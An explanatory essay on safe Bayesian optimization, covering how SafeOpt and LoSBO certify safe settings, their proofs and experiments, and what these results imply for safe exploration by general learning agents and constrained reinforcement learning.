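# What safe Bayesian optimization shows about safe exploration by general learning agents

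## How SafeOpt explores without leaving the safe region

Bayesian optimization is a method for tuning a system by trial when each trial takes a lot of time or money and no known formula links settings to results. For example, an engineer can change the gait parameters of a walking robot, run it and time it, but she cannot calculate the best gait beforehand. The method fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to pick the next setting to try, and refits it after each trial. Safe Bayesian optimization also requires every trial, and the setting the engineer finally keeps, to stay at or above a fixed safety threshold. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, and proved that under stated assumptions it meets this requirement with high probability.

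Safe exploration means learning by trying new things without causing unacceptable harm along the way. Any system that has to act before it knows what its actions do faces this problem, including general learning agents, which learn while acting across many kinds of task and situation. SafeOpt handles a much narrower case, typically tuning a few settings on one machine, but it has a proof with explicit assumptions. Anyone who wants a similar guarantee for an agent can check which of those assumptions still hold.

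Sui and colleagues developed SafeOpt with patients, film viewers and robots in mind. For example, a physician testing electrical stimulation patterns on a patient with a spinal injury wants to find the pattern that helps most, but some patterns hurt, and she cannot tell in advance which. Formally, the problem has a finite set D of possible choices and an unknown function f. In round t, the algorithm picks a choice x_t and receives a noisy reading, y_t = f(x_t) + n_t. It has to find a choice with a high value of f while keeping f(x_t) ≥ h in every round, where h is the safety threshold. The quantity that must stay at or above h is called the safety function. In the 2015 paper, it is also the reward, so a therapy that works badly enough counts as unsafe. The algorithm's choice in one round does not change the system for the next.

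### Estimates with error bars

The statistical model is nearly always a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and an uncertainty for the value of f at every point. It treats these values as random quantities, any finite group of which follows a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The user supplies a kernel, k(x, x′), a formula for how strongly the values at x and x′ vary together. With the usual kernels, this relationship weakens as the points get farther apart, which reflects the assumption that similar settings give similar results.

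After some trials, two formulas turn the readings into predictions for any point x, tried or untried:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y lists the readings, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of tried points, k(x) holds those between x and each tried point, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. The estimate μ(x) is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance s²(x) starts at its prior value, k(x, x), and drops as trials accumulate near x. The second formula does not include the readings, so the variance depends on where the trials were but not on their results. This matters for safety because, if the kernel is wrong, the variance can be very small even where the estimate is wrong.

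The upper confidence bound is u(x) = μ(x) + √β s(x) and the lower confidence bound is l(x) = μ(x) − √β s(x), where β sets how many standard deviations the interval extends on each side of the mean.

A single reading quickly becomes less informative as the distance from the tested setting grows. Suppose a machine has one dial that runs from 0 to 2. The model has a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01, and the kernel exp(−d²/1.28), where d is the distance between two settings. One trial at 0 returns an output of 0.5. The model's estimate at 0 is then about 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the two-standard-deviation interval runs from 0.30 to 0.69. At 0.8, the estimate is 0.30 and the interval runs from about −1.3 to 1.9. At 2, the trial barely changes the model's estimate or its uncertainty.

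An ordinary Bayesian optimization algorithm tests the point that looks most promising. The standard example is GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound), which *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) analysed. It picks the point with the highest upper bound, μ(x) + √β s(x), so a point can score well because its predicted reward μ(x) is high or because the uncertainty s(x) is large. Picking points by predicted reward alone tends to get stuck at a local maximum, and the uncertainty term prevents this. Srinivas and colleagues proved that GP-UCB's average regret, the gap per round between the best possible reward and the reward it earns, shrinks towards zero over time. In one of their tests, the algorithm looked for the warmest spot in a network of 46 temperature sensors while switching on as few sensors as possible, and reading a cold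 sensor wasted a little battery but harmed nobody.

On the dial, GP-UCB with two standard deviations makes its second trial near 1.35. The estimate there is only 0.12, but the upper bound is 2.06, the highest at any setting. GP-UCB does not use the lower bound, which is about −1.8 at the same point. If settings between 1.2 and 1.5 break the machine, the second trial will break it. The algorithm is working as designed. It trades low early results for information, and it has no way to represent a result that is too low to accept.

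### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

SafeOpt keeps the Gaussian process but changes the rule for choosing which point to evaluate next. Its five inputs are the set of choices D, the kernel with its noise level, the threshold h, a safe seed S₀ and a Lipschitz constant L. The safe seed is the set of choices known to be safe before exploration begins, and SafeOpt needs at least one to start. The Lipschitz constant is the greatest rate at which f can change with its input. If L is 1, then f differs by at most 0.3 between two points 0.3 apart.

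At the start of each round, SafeOpt computes the Gaussian process confidence interval for every point and intersects it with the intervals from all earlier rounds, so lower bounds never fall and upper bounds never rise. Points in the seed start with the interval from h upwards, because the user has declared them safe.

The algorithm then updates its safe set, the choices it has so far certified as safe. An untried point x′ enters the set if some point x already in it satisfies

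l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two. In words: take the worst value that f could plausibly have at x, subtract the most that f could lose on the way to x′, and check that the remainder still clears the threshold. The safe set never shrinks, and SafeOpt never runs a trial outside it.

Running trials all over the safe set would waste most of them, so SafeOpt considers only two groups of safe points. Potential expanders are points where a high reading could certify a new point as safe. A safe point x qualifies if u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ outside the safe set, which is the safe-set rule with the upper bound u(x) in place of the lower bound l(x). Potential maximizers are points that might still be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. SafeOpt runs the next trial at the point in either group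 with the widest interval, u(x) − l(x), and then updates the model.

For some rounds the safe set stays the same while the intervals inside it narrow and candidates drop out of both groups. Once there is enough evidence to certify a new point as safe, the set grows and new candidates appear. A user who wants an answer accurate to within ε can stop when no candidate has an interval wider than ε, then take the safe point with the highest lower bound.

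### One dial, worked through

The 2015 algorithm uses a single function for both reward and safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the method and its proof to safety functions that differ from the performance function, and the example needs that extension.

In the dial example, each trial now returns both the machine's output and a reading of its safety margin, which must not fall below h = 0. The margin changes by at most 1 per unit on the dial, and each reading is off by at most 0.1. The seed is the setting 0.

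The first trial, at 0, returns a margin of 0.5. The true margin there is at least 0.4, and the margin can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, so it cannot drop below zero between 0 and 0.4. SafeOpt adds every setting in that range to the safe set.

SafeOpt runs the next trial at 0.4, the edge of the safe set, because the margin is most uncertain there and a good reading would certify the most new settings. At 0 the margin lies between 0.4 and 0.6, while at 0.4 the slope limit allows anything from 0 to 1.0. The reading at 0.4 is 0.7, so the true margin there is at least 0.6. This extends the certificate to 1.0, and two trials have now certified half the dial as safe.

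Suppose, though, that the margin falls to zero at 1.2 and stays negative until 1.5. The third trial, at 1.0, returns 0.2, which certifies settings up to 1.1. The true margin at 1.1 is at most 0.1, so an accurate reading there leaves a lower bound of zero at best. That certifies nothing further, and exploration ends. Because the margin is zero at 1.2 and changes by at most 1 per unit, any setting x below 1.2 has a margin of at most 1.2 − x and can certify nothing past 1.2. The machine may run safely at setting 2 with several times the output, but SafeOpt will never try that setting, even with more trials or perfect sensors.

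This calculation uses only a slope limit and an error limit. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) presents LoSBO, a variant of SafeOpt based on these two limits. Its safety guarantee is deterministic, meaning that every trial is safe if both limits are correct. The original SafeOpt takes its lower bounds from the Gaussian process instead, so its safety guarantees hold only with high probability.

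### The reachable set and Theorem 1

What happened on the dial has a general form. Suppose that an algorithm can learn f to within an error of ε at any point it tries. From a set S of safe points it can then certify, in one step,

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x in D : f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S}.

Repeating this step from the seed until it adds nothing new gives the reachable set, which contains everything the algorithm could ever certify as safe by small steps from the seed. Sui and colleagues write it as R̄_ε(S₀). On the dial, with ε = 0.1, it extends no further than 1.1. The set depends on the seed as much as on f. If the engineer had known that setting 2 was safe, exploration could have started there, on the far side of the gap, but it would never have crossed back.

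The benchmark for SafeOpt is therefore f*_ε, the highest value of f within the reachable set. A method that avoids risking unsafe evaluations can't be expected to find the highest value of f over the whole domain.

Theorem 1 of the 2015 paper makes four assumptions. The function f is Lipschitz-continuous with constant L. It obeys an RKHS norm bound B, a limit on how complex the function is, measured relative to the Gaussian process model in use. The noise is bounded and averages zero, whatever has happened in earlier rounds. And the seed contains at least one point and only safe ones. The user then picks an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and sets the width of the confidence intervals by

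β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ),

where γ_t is the greatest amount of information that t trials could yield about f. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, two things hold together:

- f(x_t) ≥ h for every round t ≥ 1;
- f(x̂_t) ≥ f*_ε − ε for every round t ≥ t*, where x̂_t is the safe point with the highest lower bound in round t.

The first line is the safety guarantee. It covers the whole run, so with δ = 0.05 the chance of any unsafe trial is at most 5 percent, however long the run. The guarantee follows almost immediately if the confidence intervals contain f at every point in every round.

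The second line means that SafeOpt eventually recommends a choice within ε of the best reachable one. The waiting time t* is the smallest whole number for which t*/(β_t* γ_t*) is at least C₁(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1)/ε². Here C₁ depends only on the noise, and |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of points that would be reachable with perfect readings. The guarantee holds because the widest interval among the candidates keeps shrinking while the safe set stays the same. Once that interval falls below ε, either the next reading certifies a new point or the algorithm has already certified everything within reach. Since D is finite, the safe set can grow only a finite number of times.

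The formula for β_t is cautious, and users seldom apply it as written; *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) describes a serious safety issue in the bounds. The 2015 paper offers another shortcut. A user who does not know L can leave out the slope limit and certify a point when its own lower confidence bound is above the threshold. Most later robots used this version.

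### The experiments of 2015

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB and with Safe-UCB, which applies the GP-UCB rule only to points that SafeOpt's rule has certified as safe. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB both stay inside the safe set, so comparing them shows whether SafeOpt's deliberate search for expanders helps.

The first test used 100 random functions drawn from a Gaussian process over a square, which the team divided into a grid of 50 by 50 points. Each function was tested from 100 different random safe seeds, and every run lasted 100 trials. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely sampled a value below the safety threshold, while a number of GP-UCB's samples were unsafe. SafeOpt also came closer than Safe-UCB to the best reachable value on average. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because it didn't test points at the edge of the safe set that were barely acceptable themselves but would have expanded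 the set. GP-UCB found higher values than either, as expected, because it can jump across unsafe regions. The functions came from the same kind of model that SafeOpt assumes, so the test confirms that the algorithm behaves as the theorem says but doesn't show how often the assumptions hold elsewhere.

The second test used MovieLens-100k, a public collection of ratings by 943 people of 1,682 films. A film counted as unsafe if the user had rated it below the average of all ratings. The team learned a 20-number description of each film and a model of typical tastes from one group of users, then let the algorithms recommend films to other users for 300 rounds. The algorithms could choose only films the user had rated, so that a true rating was always available as feedback. One user's seed was *Return of the Jedi*, rated 5 out of 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*,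 *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold. GP-UCB explored more widely, and its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was below the threshold. Over all users, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB also made unsafe recommendations, but very rarely. Because tastes do not follow a Gaussian process exactly, this small number of failures is more informative than an absence of failures on artificial functions would be.

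The third test, which came closest to real harm, used recordings of muscle activity from rats with spinal injuries whose spinal cords were electrically stimulated. The algorithms chose electrode configurations, each described by four numbers for the positions of the cathode and anode, to produce strong activity in the lower limbs. Bad configurations set rehabilitation back and are often painful, so the response had to stay above a threshold. The team fitted the kernel to 351 stimulations with 126 distinct configurations. GP-UCB rather quickly chose configurations with responses below the threshold. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set with clearly better average responses. But the kernel came from earlier stimulations, some of which may well have been bad, and a physician with a new kind of implant would have no such data for fitting a kernel.

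### From data sets to a flying robot

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) ran SafeOpt on a real robot for the first time. The robot, a small four-rotor helicopter called the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, had to move one metre sideways and settle there. Two numbers, called gains, determine how strongly its controller reacts to position error and to speed. The team divided the possible gains into 10,000 combinations and deliberately included some that were certain to cause a crash. SafeOpt started from a stable but sluggish controller with both gains at −0.4.

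Each trial was one five-second flight, scored by how far the drone strayed from its target and how much effort it spent. The team also used this score as the safety function, because an unstable drone scores very badly. They based the threshold on 95 percent of the starting controller's cost to leave some slack. A threshold exactly at the starting controller's performance would have blocked exploration from the start. The safe-set rule subtracts an amount for distance from l(x), so if l(x) equals h, any subtraction gives a result below h.

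The team left out the Lipschitz constant and used only the Gaussian process to certify points as safe, with bounds two standard deviations wide. Over 30 flights, the algorithm first stayed close to the starting gains, then took larger steps to expand the safe region, and finally made fine adjustments around the best values. None of the flights used unsafe gains, and the tuned drone had a fast, smooth response. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have started where the model was least certain, at the corner of the search space with both gains at +0.1, and those gains make the drone unstable.

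In their 2016 experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues also used SafeOpt to tune a more sophisticated drone controller. They scored performance purely by how closely the drone tracked its target and at first used this score as the only safety function. The score favours moving as fast as possible, so SafeOpt certified very aggressive settings as safe. These settings amplify noise in the sensor signals, and the drone had a serious crash even though SafeOpt had kept the score above its threshold, as designed. The team stopped the experiment and added a second safety function, which limited the drone's rotation to 0.5 radians per second. With this limit in place, the search stopped short of the dangerous region.

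With the extra limits in place, the researchers then had the drone fly circles. They used what the algorithm had learned at 1 metre per second to explore higher speeds, up to 1.8 metres per second. They described the method as suited mostly to problems with few dimensions.

### How engineers use it today

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that applied Bayesian optimization directly to hardware. Of these, 57 used Bayesian optimization without extensions, and 16 included safe exploration. SafeOpt's way of identifying the safe set is the most popular. Engineers have used SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotors, rotary drives, walking robots and the Furuta pendulum, a laboratory device that balances a rod on a turning arm. LoSBO, the version that relies only on a slope limit and an error limit,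 has tuned a steering controller for cars.

The problems are small by machine learning standards, with the vast majority of the hardware papers tuning fewer than ten parameters. This is partly by design. An engineer who tunes an existing controller leaves the moment-to-moment decisions to it, and each flight or walk produces a single score for the setting being tested. Stenger and colleagues contrast this with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network with thousands or millions of parameters must learn to make those decisions, typically over millions of interactions. Bayesian optimization can work with tens of trials because the controller's designers have already solved most of the problem.

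Few of these users have the guarantee of Theorem 1. In most applications they fix the interval width at two or three standard deviations instead of deriving it from the theory, and they fix the kernel's settings in advance. Stenger and colleagues judge that such shortcuts often invalidate the theoretical guarantees but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. They report that nobody has yet shown outside the laboratory how to determine the interval width and kernel settings before the first trial. They add that Bayesian optimization in general still largely depends on repeated episodes of the same task, which mostly limits it to highly repetitive work.

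## The safety argument, premise by premise

The safety proof takes its simplest form in LoSBO, the variant of SafeOpt that relies on a slope limit and an error limit. LoSBO picks its trials as SafeOpt does, but it certifies new points from the latest raw reading instead of from the Gaussian process's lower bound. Suppose the last trial was at x and returned the reading y. LoSBO then adds a point x′ to the safe set if

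y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error and L, d and h are as in SafeOpt's rule. As in SafeOpt, points never leave the safe set and every trial takes place inside it.

### Four premises and an induction

The proof needs four premises:

1. A safe seed. The user can name at least one choice before the first trial, and every choice in the seed really is safe.
2. A known safety function, observed in every trial. The user has specified the quantity f that must stay at or above h, and each trial returns a reading of it that is off by at most E.
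3. Smoothness with a known bound. The value of f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the user knows L.
4. Trials that do not change the system. f is the same function in every round, whatever the algorithm has tried before.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* gives the proof by induction. The safe set contains only safe points at the start, and if that is true in one round, it is also true in the next.

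| Step | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| Every point in the first safe set is safe. | The first safe set is the seed (premise 1). |
| Points carried over from the previous round are still safe. | They were safe before, and f has not changed (premise 4). |
| At the last point tried, f(x) ≥ y − E. | The reading is off by at most E (premise 2). |
| At a newly added point, f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′). | f can fall by at most L per unit of distance (premise 3). |
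| Therefore f(x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. | This combines the two lines above with the rule for adding x′. |

LoSBO runs trials only inside the safe set, so every trial is safe. Premise 4 is easy to overlook because the paper does not list it as an assumption but includes it in the set-up, which treats f as fixed but unknown. The proof relies on premise 4 when it uses a reading from one trial to certify a point for the next.

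The dial from the previous section shows what happens when a premise is false. The algorithm certified the setting 0.4 from the first reading, 0.5, because 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0, which is the threshold. If readings can be off by 0.3 instead of 0.1, the true margin at 0.4 may be −0.2. If the margin can fall by 2 per unit instead of 1, it may be −0.4. If each run wears the machine enough to lower every margin by 0.05, it may be −0.05. In all these cases, the algorithm could follow its rule correctly and still run an unsafe trial. If the machine can also overheat but the margin does not depend on temperature, the machine can burn out even though every line of the proof is true. The drone that crashed while its score stayed above the threshold failed in this way.

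A false seed has a more limited effect because the mistake does not spread to other points. At an unsafe point, f(x) is below h, so y − E is also below h, and the reading cannot certify any point as safe. But the first trial may already have caused harm, and LoSBO may try the same point again because points never leave the safe set.

The proof still works if some of its premises are relaxed. The error limit may differ between settings and change over time, as long as the user knows it. Any known limit on how far f can drop over a given distance can replace the slope limit. Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extended the induction to several safety functions, each with its own slope and error limits. A new setting must pass the test for every function. They used the method to tune the steering controller of a test car, and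 the car never left the track.

The proof guarantees that the true value of f stays above the safety threshold, but a reading can still fall below it. For example, a setting with a true margin of 0.02 is safe, but an error of −0.1 puts its reading 0.08 below the threshold, and an operator who sees that may hit the emergency stop. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* suggests making E twice the real error limit. Every newly certified setting then has enough true margin to keep its reading above the threshold, though the safe set grows more slowly.

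### What the proof leaves out

None of the four premises involves the Gaussian process. LoSBO still uses one to decide which safe point to try next, but a bad model can only waste trials, so the user can change the kernel or the interval width during a run without affecting safety. SafeOpt does not allow this, because its intervals also determine which points count as safe. It needs a correct RKHS norm bound, and engineers have no established way to derive one from what they know about a machine. Menn and colleagues argue that users usually can't prove their assumptions but must be able to judge whether they are realistic, and a slope limit is easier to judge than a norm bound.

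In simulations, LoSBO also explored better. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* compared it with a version of SafeOpt that had the correct norm bound and theoretically valid intervals. The test used 100 random functions with 10,000 runs each, and neither algorithm ran an unsafe trial. SafeOpt's intervals were so wide that it failed to start exploring in 30 percent of runs, against 0.02 percent for LoSBO. On average, SafeOpt's final choice was 82 percent of the way from the safety threshold to the function's maximum, and LoSBO's was 91 percent of the way. (When the researchers gave SafeOpt a norm bound that was too low, it did run unsafe trials.)

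However, LoSBO lacks the guarantee in the second half of Theorem 1, that the algorithm will find nearly the best reachable choice. SafeOpt's proof of that guarantee depends on the Gaussian process and the safety rule working together, and LoSBO separates them. The researchers suspect that LoSBO would fail to explore properly on some unusual functions, though they did not encounter any in their experiments.

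An algorithm that repeats its seed forever is perfectly safe and learns almost nothing. To be useful, the method needs a further premise:

5. Few enough dimensions. The number of settings that the algorithm tunes at once is small enough for it to get anywhere with the trials it has.

The safety proof holds for any number of dials, because it uses only distances. But each reading certifies only the points within a distance of (y − E − h)/L. On the single dial, the first trial certified a fifth of the range. Suppose a machine has ten such dials, all starting at 0, and the first reading certifies the same distance. The new safe set then lies inside a box that covers a fifth of the range on each dial, so it contains less than one nine-millionth of all the combinations. SafeOpt and LoSBO also check candidate points on a grid, which is impractical above about three dimensions.

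### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

These premises place heavy demands on the user, but Sui and colleagues call the task hopeless if nothing is known about f, since the algorithm would have no basis for choosing where to start. A thought experiment called the "Heaven or Hell" problem makes this precise. In the version in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), an agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

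Hutter had earlier worked through the same example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. There are two possible worlds and m rounds. In one world, choosing action 0 in the first round brings a reward of 1 in every round, and choosing action 1 brings nothing. In the other world, the rewards are reversed. An agent that picks action 0 first therefore earns m in one world and 0 in the other.

Choosing at random helps only a little. If the agent picks action 0 with probability p, it expects to earn pm in one world and (1 − p)m in the other, and the smaller amount is at most m/2. An agent that knew which world it was in would earn m, so the regret is at least m/2 in at least one world. A more intelligent agent would do no better, because the only evidence arrives after the choice.

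A safe seed, meaning an action the agent already knows to be safe, would solve the problem because the agent could take that action. A reset, which returns the system to its starting state between trials, would also solve it because the agent could then try both actions. Smoothness alone would not help because the agent has no result yet to extrapolate from.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, found that an agent with both a safe option and a slope limit could still get stuck. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either commits to a policy it learned earlier or abstains, which always earns 0. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations, and it is positive in the most familiar situation.

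Now suppose that, over T rounds, every situation is at distance T from the familiar one. Committing might earn 1 everywhere, or its reward might fall steadily with distance, so that each attempt here loses LT − 1. Both possibilities fit the slope limit and everything else the agent knows, and abstaining is safe but doesn't reveal which is true. If the agent never commits, it misses a total reward of T in the good case. If it commits even once, it loses LT − 1 in the bad case. Either way, its regret can grow in proportion to T, so its average performance never catches up with an informed agent's.

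### An agent that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that face such choices repeatedly. Its result covers agents that are guaranteed to become "asymptotically optimal" in every environment that a computer could simulate, meaning that their expected future reward approaches the best that any policy could achieve from their current position. This standard is low because it ignores past mistakes. An agent in a trap, a state from which it cannot return to good outcomes, meets the standard because no policy could do better from there.

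The theorem has two further conditions. The first, called the "No Heaven" assumption, is that no course of action in the agent's actual environment brings nearly maximal reward forever. The second is that the event stays within reach. Some recognizable type of situation must keep recurring in which a particular course of action, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. Under these conditions, the event happens with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, then the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer cause its own destruction.

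The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it tries some course of action only five times, although the opportunity keeps coming back. Imagine a second environment that is identical, except that a sixth try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent never makes a sixth try, so it has the same experience and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, it passes up maximal reward forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out any finite number of tries.

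So the agent tries every course of action infinitely often, including the dangerous ones. If each try of a dangerous one destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. If ε is 1 percent, the chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1 percent.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

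The theorem applies only to agents guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment, so it does not show that every capable learner destroys itself. A designer can give up that guarantee. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight, lacks it. AIXI may stop exploring when it judges that the likely gain is not worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that whether AIXI then avoids traps depends on the beliefs it started with. SafeOpt also gives up the guarantee, by ruling out functions that are too steep and settling for the best reachable choice.

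### Three ways out

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that allow useful guarantees into three groups: errors are recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or the agent can get outside help.

Most theory of learning agents assumes that errors are recoverable, either because the agent regularly returns to its starting state or because it can reach any state from any other. Asymptotic optimality makes a similar assumption less obviously, by judging the agent only on what it does from its current position onwards. Hutter considered such a standard in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It counts the wrong choice between heaven and hell as one error instead of counting every reward lost as a result, which he thought fairer to an agent that had too little information. But this standard doesn't protect anyone the agent harms. Plaut and colleagues object that a self-driving car cannot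 make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

An agent with prior knowledge can avoid catastrophe, meaning harm that later good performance cannot repair, from the start. It may know exactly which actions are unsafe, or it may know one safe policy. SafeOpt and LoSBO rely mainly on such knowledge, because the user must supply the seed, the safety function and the smoothness bound before the first trial. They also require each trial to leave the system unchanged, but they don't depend on recovering from an unsafe trial.

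The remaining option is for the agent to ask a mentor, meaning a trusted person or policy that shows it what to do. Theorems show that an agent can come to perform about as well as its mentor while asking less and less often. Ebtekar and Cohen hold that an agent in fully general environments cannot guarantee safety without some such guidance. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed AI system can have a human supervisor, and note that even when help is coming, the agent may have to act safely until it arrives.

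## A starting point known to be safe

SafeOpt needs at least one setting already known to be safe before it can make its first trial, and later work has kept this requirement. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019), whose method tunes many parameters by searching along one line at a time, calls an initial safe point "unavoidable". The method in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) also starts from at least one safe setting.

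Research on other kinds of learning agents also relies on safe starting points, but these take different forms and require different knowledge. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation, and an episode is one run of a task from start to finish.

| Safe start | What the user must know in advance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe choice | One setting x with f(x) ≥ h | Controller settings that already keep a drone stable |
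| Safe policy | A policy whose expected cost over an episode stays within a limit | A cautious, rule-based driving program |
| Safe policy with known slack | Such a policy, and how far below the limit its cost stays | The same program, known to cost 4 when the limit is 10 |
| Safe default action | One action that is harmless in every situation | Declining to act |

An agent's default action has to be harmless in any situation the agent might be in, including those its earlier actions created. This is a stricter requirement than the one on the starting choice in safe Bayesian optimization, which only has to be safe on a system that starts afresh for each trial.

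### What a seed makes possible

The algorithm starts at the seed and uses the reading there to certify neighbouring points as safe. How many it can certify depends on the seed's slack, the distance between its true value and the threshold. On the dial from the earlier sections, a first reading of 0.5 let the algorithm certify every setting up to 0.4. With a first reading of 0.1, it could have certified nothing new, because the possible measurement error is also 0.1. Exploration would have ended at the seed, even though the seed was safe.

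The seed's location matters as well. *BOATS* (2024) applies safe Bayesian optimization to the control of thermoacoustic systems, where heat and sound interact. It includes a test problem with one setting, which ranges from 0 to 16. Values from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15 are safe, and the best value is 14. When SafeOpt started in the lower safe region, it found the best value there but could not reach 14. With a few seed points near 14, it could have found the best value overall.

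One remedy is to require a more informative seed. In *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) proposed an algorithm that first makes a fixed number of random trials inside the seed. It then picks the most promising point among those whose lower confidence bound clears the threshold. They compare its results with the best choice that is safe by a margin of at least ε, even if small steps from the seed would never reach it. For this to work, the trials in the seed must reduce the model's variance at that best choice to ε²/(4β) or less. This is hard to achieve with a small seed. On the dial, a trial at 0 gave almost no information about setting 2.

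Another remedy is to borrow data from a similar system. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tune antennas in simulated mobile networks. In a real network, a single trial can take up to a day. Operators can draw the seed from settings they already use, but a small or badly placed seed may leave the search stuck. The method looks for another antenna that behaved similarly when engineers tuned a different parameter, such as beam width. By default, it copies ten of that antenna's data points into the new antenna's model. In one example, this produced three separate safe regions. The borrowed points work like extra seeds, so their safety depends on how similar the two antennas are.

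*GoSafe* (2021), an algorithm for robots, first learns a set of backup policies and the states from which each can keep the robot safe. It can then try settings far from the seed, because a backup policy can take over if a trial goes wrong. This lets the search cross unsafe gaps, but the designers now need to know which states the robot can still recover from.

### Why slack matters in reinforcement learning

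In reinforcement learning, an agent takes many actions in a row, and each action affects the situation in which the agent takes the next. Much of the theory on doing this safely uses constrained Markov decision processes. In these models, each action brings a reward and a cost, and the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a limit. The agent doesn't know in advance what the costs are or how its actions change the situation.

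*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) relies on a stronger form of the safe-start assumption. It proves that an agent can, with high probability, respect the limit in every episode if it starts with a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit and knows that cost. The agent repeats the starting policy until a cautious estimate of its cost falls below the midpoint between its known cost and the limit. From then on, the agent runs the most promising policy among those whose cautious cost estimates are within the limit.

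Liu and colleagues also studied an agent that knows a strictly safe policy exists but doesn't know which one it is. For this agent, they could guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant, however long the agent runs. In that total, episodes that stay below the safety limit can offset episodes that exceed it. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, don't allow this, because avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash. Their algorithm for staying safe in every episode again requires a known strictly safe policy, along with how far that policy stays below the limit. They cite an earlier proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can stay safe in every episode and also keep regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes.

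The newest work still makes this assumption. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that balance several goals, and suggests a conservative rule-based driving controller as an example of a strictly safe policy. The paper also shows that the agent doesn't need to know the policy's cost. It can run the policy repeatedly until it has a good enough estimate, without violating any constraint. The paper's stopping rule implies that halving the slack roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. If the agent doesn't know a safe policy either, it has to accept some violations while it looks for one.

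A small calculation shows why slack is so important. Before each episode, the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to run the known safe policy or a new one. Let α be the cost limit, β the expected cost of the safe policy, and w the most that the new policy could plausibly cost. If w is above the limit, the new policy may run with probability

p = (α − β)/(w − β),

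because the expected cost, p·w + (1 − p)·β, is then exactly α. Suppose an episode has 100 steps that each cost between 0 and 1, and the limit is 10. Before the first trial, the new policy could cost as much as 100. After some trials, the agent may be able to rule out any cost above 20.

| Cost of the safe policy | Slack | Chance of running the new policy if it could cost 100 | Chance if it could cost 20 |
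|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 in 16 | 3 in 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 in 91 | 1 in 11 |
| 10 | 0 | Never | Never |

With little slack, the agent follows the safe policy nearly all the time, though that policy may perform badly, and learns slowly about other policies. With no slack, it never learns anything about a policy that might exceed the limit.

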